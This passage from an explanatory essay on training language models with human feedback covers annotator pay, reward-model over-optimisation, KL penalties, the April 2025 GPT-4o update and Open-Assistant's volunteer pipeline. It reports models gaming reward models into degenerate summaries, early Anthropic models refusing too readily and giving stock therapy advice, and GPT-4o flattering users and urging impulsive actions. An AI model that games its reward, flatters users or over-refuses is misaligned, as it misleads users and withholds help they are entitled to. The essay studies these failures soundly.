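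Some of these conditions directly affect label quality. Employers often set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given such estimates felt they were often too short for accurate work. Overall, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also criticise non-disclosure agreements, which discourage workers from speaking about problems that developers might want to know about.

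The Nation (2025) reported that general raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that employs people to rate Google's AI, started at $16 an hour. It also reported that GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters, and that those hired through staffing agencies received only about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their cut. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the labelling company Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom helped to train language models. At Outlier, time spent on training and in meetings was mostly unpaid.

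In an anonymous survey of the contractors for InstructGPT, 17 of the 19 who answered agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. OpenAI ran the survey, and fewer than half of the contractors replied. Still, these people had steady work, clear instructions and researchers who answered their questions, while a worker whose tasks come and go without warning has none of these. Such support costs money too, so a low price per label may only mean that the annotators are bearing part of the cost.

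### Known faults of human judgement

More money and better conditions would remove some errors but not all. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on these errors and separates problems that better practice could largely solve from those that would remain however carefully a developer applied RLHF.

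Rushed labeling is a solvable problem. Companies often pay annotators per example, which rewards rushing, and some knowledge workers now have chatbots do their tasks, so the labels no longer reflect human opinions. The choice of annotators is another solvable problem. OpenAI chose annotators partly for their agreement with its researchers, which helps keep labels consistent but also filters out people with other views.

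Harder problems begin when annotators can't see what is wrong. In a summarization study cited by Casper and colleagues, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors. Programmers also overlook security flaws in code written by an AI assistant. Annotators can also approve a wrong answer because it is worded confidently. The reward model learns from their approval, so training then rewards the generative model for confident wording. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't correct this, because every annotator who makes the mistake adds another example of it.

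Comparisons also don't record how much better one output is than the other. Casper and colleagues give an example in which annotators always value behaviour A at 1. Behaviour B is worth 10, but annotators recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise give it 0. They will choose A over B in 60% of comparisons, although they value B at 4 on average. A model trained on their choices will learn to produce A.

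Not all disagreement between annotators is error. Across three studies, including the two later OpenAI projects, annotators agreed with one another or with researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. Developers usually train reward models as if the disagreements were noise, so the models follow the majority's preference even where a minority has good reason to differ. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that for text about a minority group, a developer might want to give more weight to annotators from that group. That would require collecting several labels on the same comparison and knowing something about who gave them.

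## Why a model must be moved in small steps

The game-playing agents of 2017 drifted into situations that no label covered, where their reward models' scores could be badly wrong. Language models drift in the same way. When they are trained too hard for high scores, the scores keep rising while people's opinion of the outputs falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. To avoid this, developers keep the trained model close to the model it started from, and collect new labels when they want to move it further.

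### Where the scores go wrong

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained one of their summarising models too far against its reward model. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a flatmate's rent and a secretive girlfriend used nearly the same words, and most ended with a plea such as "pls halp". The model had learned a pattern that the reward model scored highly for almost any post.

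Ordinary reward models have milder faults that training can exploit in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries by editing them. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. That model also scored a post's title written twice higher than the same title written once in about 42% of cases.

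*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a similar fault. The researchers wrote two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. The first admitted to not knowing, and the second was fluent but wrong, giving the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the wrong answer much higher. Its training data contained only model-written replies, so a reply written by a researcher fell outside that data.

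Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to the labels. The researchers had asked annotators to pick the more harmful of two replies to a dangerous request, in order to expose weaknesses. The labels therefore recorded what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a difficult request looked like. A flat refusal was enough for a very high score, so training produced refusals and stock advice.

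### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model produces output y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model does, then

KL = the average of ln [π(y) / π₀(y)], over outputs y drawn from the trained model.

If training has changed nothing, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the KL divergence is 0. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The starting model gives each reply half the time, and the trained model gives the first reply 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

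The KL divergence is larger for real texts because the changes at each token add up. It was 18 for Stiennon and colleagues' final model with 1.3 billion parameters. Over a 40-token summary, that makes each token about 1.6 times as likely, on average, as under the starting model. For the model that wrote the gymnastics summary, the KL divergence was 250.

Developers can build this measure into the reward. Instead of the reward model's score r alone, training maximises

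r(x, y) − β × ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where x is the prompt and β is a number the developer chooses. Averaged over many outputs, this is the reward minus β times the KL divergence. If the trained model has become 100 times as likely to produce some output, the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.23 points means that people would choose the output 56% of the time. At β = 0.35, the penalty is 1.61 points, which corresponds to 83%. A large β therefore allows big changes only where the reward model predicts a big improvement.

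Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from producing outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training, and it stops the model from settling on one way of answering everything. Their 1.3-billion-parameter models show how strongly β controls the distance, although the runs used different versions of the reward model:

| β | KL divergence from the starting model |
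|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 18 to 19 |

### Limiting each update

A second limit applies to each adjustment during training. Most of the projects described so far that steer language models used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between generating a batch of outputs with the current model and adjusting the model several times on that batch. The further these adjustments move the model, the less the batch represents its current outputs. Without a limit, repeated adjustments often changed the model so much that performance collapsed.

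The algorithm estimates an advantage A for each action, which is how much better the result was than expected. For a language model, an action is the choice of one token. The algorithm also computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its probability before the update. With a limit of 0.2, it maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × A, and (ratio, held between 0.8 and 1.2) × A.

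Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 10%, and the token led to a better reply than expected. Raising the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 12%, where the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2. If the token led to a worse reply than expected, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 8%, where the ratio is 0.8. These limits don't apply to changes in the wrong direction. If the probability of the good token falls to 5%, the objective still reflects the full drop, so later adjustments can correct it.

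Schulman and colleagues tested this rule, called clipping, on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, using a scale on which random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Without any limit the average was −0.39, because on one task the agent did far worse than random. Limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gave averages of 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 respectively. Versions that used a KL penalty between updates scored from 0.62 to 0.74. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), clipping approximates a strict limit on each update with less computation than enforcing one exactly.

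Clipping limits each change relative to the previous version of the model, so it doesn't keep the model near its starting point. If 25 updates in a row each raised a token's probability by the full 20%, the token would end up about 95 times as likely. Controlling the total distance requires either a limit measured from the starting model, such as the KL penalty, or stopping training.

### How quality rises and then falls

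To find out how far they could optimise a model before its summaries got worse, Stiennon and colleagues trained several models, each with a different KL penalty, against an earlier version of their reward model. Annotators then compared the summaries with those that the Reddit users had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people's preferences fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher scores were worse. Optimising for ROUGE, a standard automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a human-written one, started to make summaries worse sooner, and annotators liked its best summaries much less.

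Tracing such a curve precisely with human judges would take a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in their place. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with this "gold" model and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized language models for high scores from these smaller reward models and measured how the gold model's score changed.

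They optimized against the reward model using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n replies and the one with the highest reward model score is selected. Best-of-n sampling involves no training, and a larger n means stronger optimization.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the true score fell to −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, though. With n = 30,000, the model picked an answer about potholes, which had a slightly higher true score than the sponge.

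Averaged over many questions, the results followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let the starting model's true score be 0. For reinforcement learning, the true score was close to

R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b are numbers fitted to each reward model. The best-of-n curve has the same form with d in place of ln d. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

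The top of the curve is where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b × ln d − b, so at the peak

ln d = a/b − 1.

Take a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, which are invented but convenient values. Then ln d = 2, so d is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55. The height of the peak works out as b × d, or 1.48. Other points on the same curve are:

| d | KL divergence | True score |
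|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

Past a KL divergence of 403, the model is worse than before training. A poorer reward model has a larger b, and with b = 0.25 the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 16 and reaches only 1.01. In the experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of b, so developers could safely optimize further against them.

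Gao and colleagues separate two causes, the first of which is random error. If each score is the true quality plus an error, some outputs score highly only because their errors were large. When the errors vary as much as the quality does, only half of any apparent gain is real. Such error makes progress slower than it looks, but the real gain still grows with the score, so it cannot explain the fall.

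The fall comes mainly from the second cause, outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better among the judged outputs, the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

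Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that it made training more stable and reduced cases where the reward model gave high scores but people gave low ones. Lambert also expects a stronger penalty to reduce over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues found that the true score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Bai and colleagues set β to only 0.001 and suspected they could have left the penalty out.

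KL divergence is also only a rough guide when comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve a similar gain, so a safe limit for one method may not suit another.

### Do small steps need many labels?

The size of each training adjustment is different from the total change in the model. People often confuse the two when they argue that developers need a great many labels because they can move a model only a little at a time.

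Clipping doesn't add to the number of labels a developer needs, because the reward model rather than a person scores the outputs behind each adjustment. Stiennon and colleagues' final models each produced a million summaries during reinforcement learning, about 15 for every comparison the team had collected. Scoring ten million would have taken more computing but no more labels. Halving the size of each adjustment would have required roughly twice as many adjustments, and the run for their larger model already took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

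How far a model can be moved in total does depend on labels, because they determine how far from the starting model the reward model stays accurate. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons instead of once reduced the loss on new comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. Training once on 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more labels always helped, but the researchers found no simple formula for how much.

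Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The smaller of the KL divergence K and ln M, where M is the number of labels, limits how much the model can improve. If K is below ln M, the developer is wasting labels, and if K is above it, the extra distance brings no further gain and may do harm. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 labels doubles ln M from 6.9 to 13.8, which doubles the useful KL divergence but raises the best possible improvement by only 41%.

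Steering a model with preference labels resembles choosing the best item from a list. M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M different outputs. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 outputs is a little over three standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000,000 is a little under five, so most of the improvement comes from the first few thousand outputs.

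Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges. The tests used best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning. For their smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern held even when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

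The theory also assumes that developers choose all the pairs without knowing which outputs are good. A developer who collects labels in stages can do better by having people judge outputs that earlier training has improved.

### Collecting labels as the model moves

On-policy labels are labels on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one. Stiennon and colleagues collected some during their project. They added about 17,600 comparisons after training the reward model used in their over-optimisation test and before training the final one. Roughly 12,000 of these included at least one summary from a model already steered by reinforcement learning.

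Bai and colleagues made this a regular cycle. They trained the best model they could, had annotators compare its replies, added the new labels to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and then a new language model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that their team and Meta's each repeated the cycle about once a week.

An earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues showed why new labels might be necessary. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then steered language models with the first reward model and checked them with the second. The two gave similar scores early in training, but later the first gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the language models were exploiting faults specific to the first. The test may miss faults that both reward models share.

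To check that the benefit came from fresh labels rather than from more labels, the team trained two 52-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from early models. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of outputs picked by best-of-n sampling, and 15,000 comparisons of outputs from models already trained with RLHF. Annotators clearly preferred the second model. The experiment covered only helpfulness, and because it added both new kinds of comparison at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of labeling outputs from RLHF-trained models.

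Meta's team likewise collected labels on the latest version of Llama 2's chat model before each new round of training, to keep the reward model accurate. The team gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in all, about 100,000 per batch, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. It also kept about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets in the reward model's training data throughout. These compared other models' outputs, but they did no harm and may have made the reward model harder to exploit.

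The formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the gain from collecting labels repeatedly. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true score ends up b × d × ln k higher than after a single round. On the invented curve above, one round to d = 7.4 gives 1.48, while four rounds of 1.85 each give about 3.5. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. It also assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas Bai and colleagues trained a new model each time. Gao and colleagues expect the benefit to run out after some number of rounds.

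The labels also get harder to learn from as the model improves. Anthropic's final reward model predicted annotators' choices correctly 74% of the time for outputs from early models, but only 67% for outputs from later ones, because the later replies were all fairly good. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the repeated procedure as effective but expensive and slow, since every round needs more paid judgements. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) offers a recipe for groups outside the large companies, because those groups had lacked the data and training details to reproduce the procedure.

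Repeated rounds of training can go wrong even with accurate labels. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study the case where each round's model supplies both the outputs for comparison and the starting point for the next round's KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has two good replies and 70% of people prefer the first. The starting model gives each reply half the time, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.2. By the paper's formula, one round of training multiplies the odds of the first reply by about 2.7, so the model gives it 73% of the time. If the starting point is updated after every round, the figure rises to 88% after the second round, 95% after the third and 98% after the fourth. Each step was modest, but the reply that 30% of people prefer has almost disappeared. If every round had used the original starting point, the figure would have stayed at 73%.

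When people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model can swing back and forth instead of settling. Chen and colleagues show that updating the model more gently and drawing some outputs from other sources can prevent both problems. Developers had already found similar remedies by trial and error. Bai and colleagues collected labels on several versions of their model at once to keep the outputs varied. The third version of Meta's model, trained only on outputs from the second, became worse at writing rhyming lines, and the team fixed this by adding back the best outputs from all earlier versions.

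### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Fresh labels on a model's own outputs are useful only if they measure what the developer wants. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

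OpenAI already used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies to shape its models, and for this update it made them an additional reward signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But adding it, along with the update's other changes, reduced the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

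An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points higher overall. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 points higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards flattery. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and the users' thumbs may all be sincere.

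These labels came from real users and concerned the model's own replies, so they were neither outdated nor in short supply. But a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked a reply when they read it, not that the reply was good advice. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The experiments by Gao and colleagues could not have revealed this kind of failure, because their labels came from the same gold model that served as the ground truth.

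OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update either. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company told its testers to look at tone and style but didn't ask them specifically about flattery. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well in trials that gave some of them the new version and others the old one. Those trials depended on users' immediate reactions, as the thumbs did, so a model that pleased people in the moment was likely to pass.

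## How Open-Assistant split the work among 13,500 volunteers

OpenAI and Meta could keep collecting labels on their newest models because they could pay contractors, and OpenAI could also ask ChatGPT's users. Most researchers could do neither. Open-Assistant, which began in December 2022, recruited volunteers to write, review and rank chatbot conversations on a public website, then published the conversations for anyone to use. More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks.

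### The case for volunteers

In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) argue that every stage of the InstructGPT procedure depends mainly on the quality of its data. Human feedback is expensive to create and often stays inside the company that paid for it. As a result, a few laboratories did most of the research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and outsiders could not repeat their experiments or try different ones.

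A language model had written most of the open datasets available in early 2023. Kilcher and colleagues considered these datasets limited in complexity, creativity and quality, because the model worked from a fixed list of instruction types. Vicuna, an open chatbot, was trained on requests written by people and replies written by a model. Open-Assistant's organisers wanted people to write both the requests and the replies.

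The main argument for a public dataset is that a research group with little money can train on it, check its quality and filter out what it doesn't want. Open-Assistant's volunteers worked without pay, but each judgement still took as long as a paid one, so the project had to use their time well.

### The founders and their plan

LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* names four founders. Yannic Kilcher has a large YouTube following, Andreas Köpf led the technical work, Christoph Schuhmann led the organisation, and Huu Nguyen came from the company Ontocord. Schuhmann had also co-founded LAION, the association for open AI that organised the project. LAION's earlier image datasets helped make the image generator Stable Diffusion possible, according to Hahn's *OpenAssistant*.

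Open-Assistant's code repository dates to 13 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. An early appeal, LAION's *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, invited members of the LAION and Kilcher communities on Discord, a group chat service, to pick up unassigned tasks. The team's slides of 4 January 2023, LAION's *OpenAssistant Data Collection MVP*, set a target of 15 January for opening data collection to the crowd. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows a message written on 18 January.

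LAION's plan followed the three stages of InstructGPT:

1. Collect more than 50,000 prompts with good replies, all written by people.
2. Have a model produce several replies to each prompt, and ask volunteers to rank them from best to worst. Several people would rank each set independently, because some volunteers might be careless or malicious.
3. Train a reward model on the rankings and use it for RLHF.

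The team would then return to step 2 with the improved model. LAION also hoped to eventually build an assistant that could look up information, use other software, and run on a home computer.

Stanley (2023), one of the developers, reported on 15 April 2023 that the project had collected more than 50,000 pairs of instructions and replies, which met the first target. LAION changed step 2 so that volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers, and left the ranking of model outputs for later. Kilcher and colleagues explain that they already needed rankings of the human replies to control quality, filter spam and select training data.

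This saved work because one reply could serve both as an example to copy and as an item to rank. But it gave up the main benefit of the original plan, labels on the model's own outputs. Open-Assistant's reward model was trained on human replies and then had to score a model's replies. The reverse mismatch had caused errors in Anthropic's reward model.

### Conversations that branch

Open-Assistant stored its conversations as trees, each starting from one prompt. Several people could reply to that prompt, and others could follow up on each reply, so the conversation branched wherever a message had more than one reply. Volunteers wrote both the prompter's and the assistant's messages. Any path from the opening prompt to a later message is called a thread and reads as an ordinary conversation.

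Kilcher and colleagues publish the settings in use near the end of data collection. The target was nine messages per tree, with at most two assistant replies to a prompt and one follow-up to each assistant reply. A tree that fills these limits evenly has:

| Level | Messages |
|---|---|
| Opening prompt | 1 |
| Assistant replies to it | 2 |
| Follow-ups from a prompter | 2 |
| Assistant replies to the follow-ups | 4 |

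The nine messages contain four complete conversations of four messages each, which would take 16 messages if written separately. At three points, the tree has two replies to the same message, so volunteers can compare them with the whole preceding conversation in view. The settings also allowed deeper trees, so not every finished tree had this shape.

### Five kinds of task

Volunteers worked on the website or through Discord bots, programs that sent them tasks as private messages. They could choose a type of task or accept a random one, which the software drew according to what the project needed most. The five types were writing an opening prompt, replying as the assistant, replying as the prompter, labelling a message, and ranking replies.

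Replying as the assistant took the most effort, because a good answer often required research. Many volunteers still told the organisers that they enjoyed it most, because the topics varied. For prompters' follow-ups, the organisers mainly wanted variety and set no strict quality standard. A prompter could ask for clarification, change the request or change the subject.

The published guidelines required volunteers writing as the assistant to check facts against credible sources and warn users about risks in subjects such as medicine, law and chemistry. When a user wanted an opinion, volunteers had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. The organisers preferred warnings to blanket refusals but expected volunteers to refuse illegal or highly inappropriate requests. They also barred prompters from writing requests that the assistant could only refuse. This rule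 kept out of the data many requests of the kind that had taught Anthropic's early models to refuse too readily.

Volunteers labelling a message first judged whether it was spam. Further questions covered guideline breaches such as hate speech, personal information or the wrong language. Volunteers could also grade the message on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity, politeness and humour. The software requested the full set of labels for every opening prompt and assistant reply, but for only 10% of reviews of prompters' follow-ups. The other reviews required only the mandatory questions.

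Volunteers ranked replies by dragging them into order, and could mark all of them as factually wrong. Accuracy and helpfulness mattered most. A reply that admitted not knowing the answer ranked below a correct reply but above an incorrect one, whereas Anthropic's reward model had given a higher score to the fluent wrong answer about presidential elections.

The guidelines also warned against ranking by length and asked assistants to be concise, but the page for writing a reply displayed a progress bar that the developers had added to encourage longer messages. Since reward models easily learn to favour length, the bar may have affected what the project's model learned.

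### Why the steps were so small

Most volunteers on an open project do a little work and leave. If each person had to write a whole conversation, anyone who left early would leave it unfinished. Open-Assistant's software instead built many conversation trees at once, one task at a time. A volunteer could write one reply and never return, and others could still review and rank it and continue the conversation.

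One drawback of the small steps was that the person writing a follow-up question usually hadn't asked the opening one and had to guess what the original prompter still wanted to know. Real users follow up because an answer failed to help them or raised something new, so these guesses may not resemble real follow-ups.

### What one finished tree takes

Writing the nine messages in a tree is a small part of the work. Under the published settings, three volunteers review every message, including the opening prompt, for a total of 27 reviews. Each pair of competing replies also needs three rankings, so an evenly filled tree, which has three such pairs, needs nine.

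| Task | Number per tree |
|---|---|
| Writing a message | 9 |
| Reviewing a message | 27 |
| Ranking two replies | 9 |
| Total | 45 |

The average volunteer completed about 46 tasks, enough for roughly one tree, although a few did far more. The 10,968 finished trees average 8.4 messages each, close to the target of nine.

These 45 tasks produce only three merged preferences between replies. To illustrate with invented times, suppose an assistant reply takes 10 minutes, a ranking 2 minutes and every other task 1 minute. The tree then takes 108 minutes, including 60 for writing the six assistant replies and 18 for ranking. This would be a very slow way to collect preference labels alone, but Open-Assistant also wanted the replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

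### From prompt to finished tree

The software tracked each tree through a series of states. A new tree started in initial review, where several volunteers judged whether its prompt was suitable. If they found spam or unsuitable content, the software moved the tree to the "aborted low grade" state and removed it from the dataset. Otherwise the tree started growing, and the software assigned reply and review tasks until it reached its target size. The project's programming guide, LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, lists ten states, including ones for trees that are collecting rankings, waiting in a backlog for rankings, or ready for export.

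The initial review matters because every other message in the tree depends on the prompt. If moderators delete a message, they must also delete everything written in response to it, since those messages make no sense without it. In the nine-message tree, deleting one of the two replies to the opening prompt also removes three other messages. Rejecting the prompt at the start wastes only four tasks, while deleting it after the tree is complete wastes all 45.

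When requesting replies in a growing conversation tree, the software prioritized messages with fewer than two, which made it more likely that volunteers would have replies to rank. If more than 25 people skipped replying to a message, the software halted the whole tree, because the skips probably meant something was wrong with the conversation.

Writing opening prompts was particularly popular, but a prompt that takes a minute or two to write creates 44 further tasks under the published settings, most of them less attractive. The project therefore put volunteers' prompts into a pool, and the software drew a limited number by lottery to continue. The software stopped requesting new prompts while 100 trees were active, and in any language where 1,000 prompts were waiting. When the project published its data, 52,159 of its 66,497 trees were still single prompts waiting to be drawn.

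A single prompt has some value because developers can later give it to a model to answer. But most people who contributed only opening prompts never saw anyone reply to them.

### Points, leaderboards and the Trollboard

OpenAI's later teams had controlled quality by screening their annotators. Open-Assistant accepted contributions from unscreened volunteers, so it relied on other volunteers to check their work.

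Open-Assistant relied mainly on a points system. Volunteers earned points for every task, and more for an assistant reply than for a prompt. The software held back a large share of the points until others had seen the work. A reply earned more if reviewers accepted it and rankers placed it high, and it lost points if they agreed that it was spam or voted it down, so a rushed reply was likely to score lower. Points are a weaker incentive than wages, and they only motivate people who care about them.

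The points counted toward daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and volunteers rose through levels as their totals grew. LAION's *Get Leaderboard* lists what the software recorded about each person, including the number of tasks of each kind, how many replies reviewers accepted, how many replies ranked first, second or third, and how many days in a row the person had contributed. LAION's plan also promised merchandise to the top contributors.

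Moderators had another board, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes on their messages. The moderators were also volunteers, and there were far too few of them to read everything. They could start with the users at the top of the board, look through all their messages and delete some or all of them. The software also automatically deleted any reply with more than four red flags. It kept deleted messages but left them out of the training data. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had identified careless annotators too late to exclude their work.

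To check the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, an automatic classifier of offensive text, on 74,781 messages in five languages. Volunteers and moderators had removed 3,422 of these, or about 4.6%. The removed messages had higher average scores than the remaining ones in every category, including sexually explicit text (1.39% against 0.18%) and attacks on a person's identity (0.65% against 0.12%).

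Kilcher and colleagues take this as evidence that moderation worked. The removed messages were worse on average, but this doesn't show how many bad messages got through. Even the removed messages had low scores, which suggests that people deleted most of them for reasons other than toxicity, such as factual errors, poor grammar or a deleted message further up the tree. Detoxify can't detect confident but false answers, so reviewers had to check the facts themselves.

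### Keeping out ChatGPT's answers

Volunteers could produce an assistant reply in seconds by pasting in an answer from ChatGPT. The points system made this more tempting, because assistant replies earned the most points and a polished answer was likely to rank well. Such replies would have turned the dataset into another collection of model-written text, which the founders had set out to replace.

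The guidelines prohibited copying from ChatGPT, and moderators banned offenders and deleted their contributions. The developers also searched for and removed messages containing telltale phrases, such as "as a large language model" or a mention of a September 2021 knowledge cutoff. Other volunteers could vote down answers that seemed generic.

A search for telltale phrases misses ChatGPT text if the volunteer deleted those phrases before submitting it. The search could also flag honest work. The guidelines required volunteers writing as the assistant to remind users, on risky topics, that a language model can be wrong, and a careful volunteer might word that reminder almost as ChatGPT would. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some generated text probably remains and that users of the data may need to filter it further.

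### Merging rankings that disagree

People who rank the same replies often disagree, so the project had to combine their rankings into one. It used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. The method treats each volunteer's ranking as a ballot and each reply as a candidate.

The ranked pairs method first counts, for every pair of replies, how many people preferred each one. It then goes through the majority preferences from the most lopsided to the closest, locking in each one unless it would contradict those already locked in. Contradictions arise because a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when every member's own ranking is consistent.

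Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies. Four of them choose A, B, C in that order, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. The pairs come out as follows:

| Result | For | Against | What the method does |
|---|---|---|---|
| B beats C | 7 | 2 | Locks it |
| A beats B | 6 | 3 | Locks it |
| C beats A | 5 | 4 | Skips it |

If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A must rank above C. The result "C beats A" contradicts this, so the method drops it, and the final order is A, B, C. Five of the nine volunteers preferred C to A, but this was the narrowest majority, so overruling it departs least from the volunteers' preferences. Averaging each reply's position instead would leave A and B tied at 1.89.

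By the end, Open-Assistant rarely needed the full method. With only two replies per prompt, no circle is possible, and the method reduces to a majority vote among three people. The settings changed during collection, though, and the ranks in the published data run from 0 to 15, so at least one prompt had 16 ranked replies. With three replies and three rankers, a circle can arise only when all three majorities are 2 to 1, and then the strength of the majorities can't decide which result to drop. Such cases are rare, since even random rankings would produce a circle in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%.

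Merging people's rankings always discards how strongly they agreed. Open-Assistant trained its reward model on the merged order, so a 2–1 split counted the same as a unanimous choice. Asking three people to rank the same replies also took time they could have spent comparing other pairs. OpenAI's later teams mostly used one judgement per comparison, but Open-Assistant's organisers knew too little about any one volunteer to rely on a single judgement.

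## What Open-Assistant's data achieved and why the project ended

Open-Assistant released its first dataset, oasst1, in April 2023, about three months after the website opened to volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues count 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. A few heavy contributors completed a large share of the 625,000 tasks that produced this data.

The 10,968 complete conversation trees contained about 92,000 messages, or 57% of the total. Most of the other messages were opening prompts that nobody had answered, and about 17,000 belonged to trees that were still growing.

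The project produced fewer preference labels than volunteer-written replies, which developers could use as examples for supervised fine-tuning. At three pairs of competing replies per tree, the finished trees contain roughly 33,000 comparisons, or one for every 19 tasks.

### What the models gained

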